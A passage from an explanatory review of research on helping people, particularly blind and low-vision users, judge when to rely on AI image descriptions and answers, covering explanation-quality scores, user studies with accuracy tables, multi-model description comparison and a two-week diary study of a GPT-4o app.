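To measure contrastiveness, their program hides every candidate answer that appears in the explanation, so that an explanation for "noon" can't score well just by repeating the word. It then turns each candidate into a statement, such as "The photo was taken at noon", and a language model estimates how strongly the explanation supports each statement.

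Multiplying the two scores gives a single number. For the explanation of the wrong answer "noon", this is 0.50 × 0.57, or about 0.29.

How well the combined score tracks correctness depends on the questions. On A-OKVQA, a set of questions about everyday photographs, the score averaged 0.301 higher for right answers than for wrong ones. The gap was 0.126 on the academic questions of MMMU-Pro and 0.056 on VizWiz, whose photographs were taken by blind people. For GPT-4o's answers on VizWiz, the score was 0.082 higher for wrong answers, though this could be due to chance.

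An expert checked 20 of those "wrong" answers that had a visual fidelity above 0.9 and judged 12 of them valid. In one of the 12, GPT-4o had answered "downtown Toronto", while the reference answers were general descriptions such as "tall buildings". The other eight are more worrying because they were wrong even though the checking model had confirmed nearly every detail in their explanations.

He and colleagues then tested whether the scores helped readers. Participants saw a question, an answer and an explanation from LLaVA-1.5, but not the photograph. They could judge the answer correct or incorrect, or say they were unsure. Half of the answers were wrong. Each condition had 30 participants, who judged ten answers each. These are the results for A-OKVQA, with the acceptance of right answers calculated from the published rates:

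| Shown with the explanation | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Accuracy, leaving out "unsure" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 79% | 59% |
| A random number, labelled as the AI's confidence | 51% | 69% | 60% |
| Visual fidelity | 59% | 83% | 63% |
| Contrastiveness | 57% | 85% | 64% |
| Combined score | 45% | 81% | 70% |

When readers saw only the explanation, they accepted most of the wrong answers. The combined score lowered that rate by about 15 points without making them reject more of the right answers, so it improved appropriate reliance.

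A test needs to measure how often people accept right answers as well as wrong ones. The random number reduced acceptance of wrong answers by 10 points, about two-thirds of the combined score's effect. But it reduced acceptance of right answers just as much, so it had made readers warier in general without making them better at judging.

Changing the label on a score made little difference, so readers seem to have responded more to the number than to what it measured. Describing visual fidelity in words worked better than giving a number. Readers accepted 45% of the wrong answers when they saw up to two details that the checking model had confirmed and up to two that it had not, compared with 59% when they saw only the score. Readers can also use a list of doubtful details to decide what to ask someone who can see the picture.

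In a follow-up experiment, participants judged each answer first without the explanation, then with it, and finally with a score as well. In the group that later saw a visual fidelity score, the share of "unsure" responses fell from 65% to 19% when the explanation appeared, but accuracy among those who gave a verdict did not improve, going from 67% to 63%.

The participants were online workers with university degrees, and He and colleagues did not recruit them as blind users. The experiment imitates only one part of a blind person's situation, not seeing the picture, and only during a short task.

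### Why blind users are a distinct case

Blind people often ask an AI to describe something because they can't see it, so they can't check a doubtful description by looking, as a sighted gardener could with a leaf. *Playing telephone with generative models* (2025) calls this "compelled reliance", meaning that the person has to depend on the model whether or not it is trustworthy.

Blind people can check an AI's answer by comparing several apps, taking another photograph from a different angle, using touch or smell, or asking a sighted person. But *Beyond Being Accurate* (2026) notes that errors remain hard to detect, and that some AI systems use heatmaps as explanations, which are visual. *It's trained by non-disabled people* (2025) describes an experiment in which blind and low-vision participants used an app to identify common foods. They caught only half of its errors, even after repeated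 attempts, possibly because many of the packages had similar shapes and sizes.

Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025), in *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, tried to make comparison easier. They asked 15 blind and low-vision people to point out unreliable claims in descriptions of nine difficult images. For some images participants received one description, and for others they received nine, three each from GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. In a third condition, a program combined the nine and pointed out where they agreed and disagreed:

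| What participants received | Claims reported as unreliable, per image | Perceived reliability, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|
| One description | 0.53 | 5.78 |
| List of nine descriptions | 2.24 | 4.76 |
| Combined version | 2.62 | 3.93 |

The extra reports were mostly justified. With the combined version, 13 of the 104 factual claims that participants reported were false alarms, compared with 5 of 23 with one description. But nine descriptions contain more errors than one, so the fivefold increase overstates how much better people became at detecting them. The images were deliberately hard, so lower trust was appropriate here. The study doesn't show whether people would also lose trust in good descriptions of easy images.

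When participants had one description, they cited a lack of detail for 13 of the 24 claims they reported, and tentative language for another five. Neither reason would lead them to suspect an invented detail that was stated firmly, but both might lead them to suspect an accurate statement that a label is too blurred to read. When participants had several descriptions, they relied almost entirely on disagreements among them, which can't expose a mistake that all three models make.

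### People asking about their own photographs

In *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026) followed 20 blind and low-vision people who used an AI app on their own photographs for two weeks in late 2024. The app, which ran on GPT-4o, gave a one-sentence description of each photograph and then answered questions about it. Participants used it to check medicine doses and allergens, and in one case to watch a guide dog during exercise.

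Of the descriptions, 91.8% contained no invented details. The follow-up answers were much less reliable. The researchers classed 22.2% as incorrect, and the app declined to answer in another 10.8% of cases. Errors were most common in answers about text or graphics, 34.6% of which contained at least one. Many errors were hard to notice, such as a medicine dose given as 100 mg instead of 200 mg.

Participants still rated the app's information 3.76 out of 5 for trustworthiness on average. Only 26 of 446 completed diary entries received one of the two lowest ratings. An entry could cover several answers, so this proportion can't be compared directly with the 22.2%, but it suggests that many errors went unnoticed. Low ratings usually came from people who had discovered a mistake, for example by acting on the answer. One participant gave the lowest satisfaction score after the app misread an aeroplane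 seat number and caused confusion during boarding.

The study had no control group, and all the participants were experienced users of such apps. The researchers had told them not to base critical decisions on the AI alone. The ratings therefore show how much people trusted the answers, but not how often they acted on a wrong one or whether they would have managed better without the app.

A controlled trial could randomly assign some users to receive the app's answers with a list of unconfirmed details, and others to receive the answers alone. All users would record whether they accepted each answer, and a sighted person would then check the photograph. For a question about a medicine, this check would have to come before the user took a dose.
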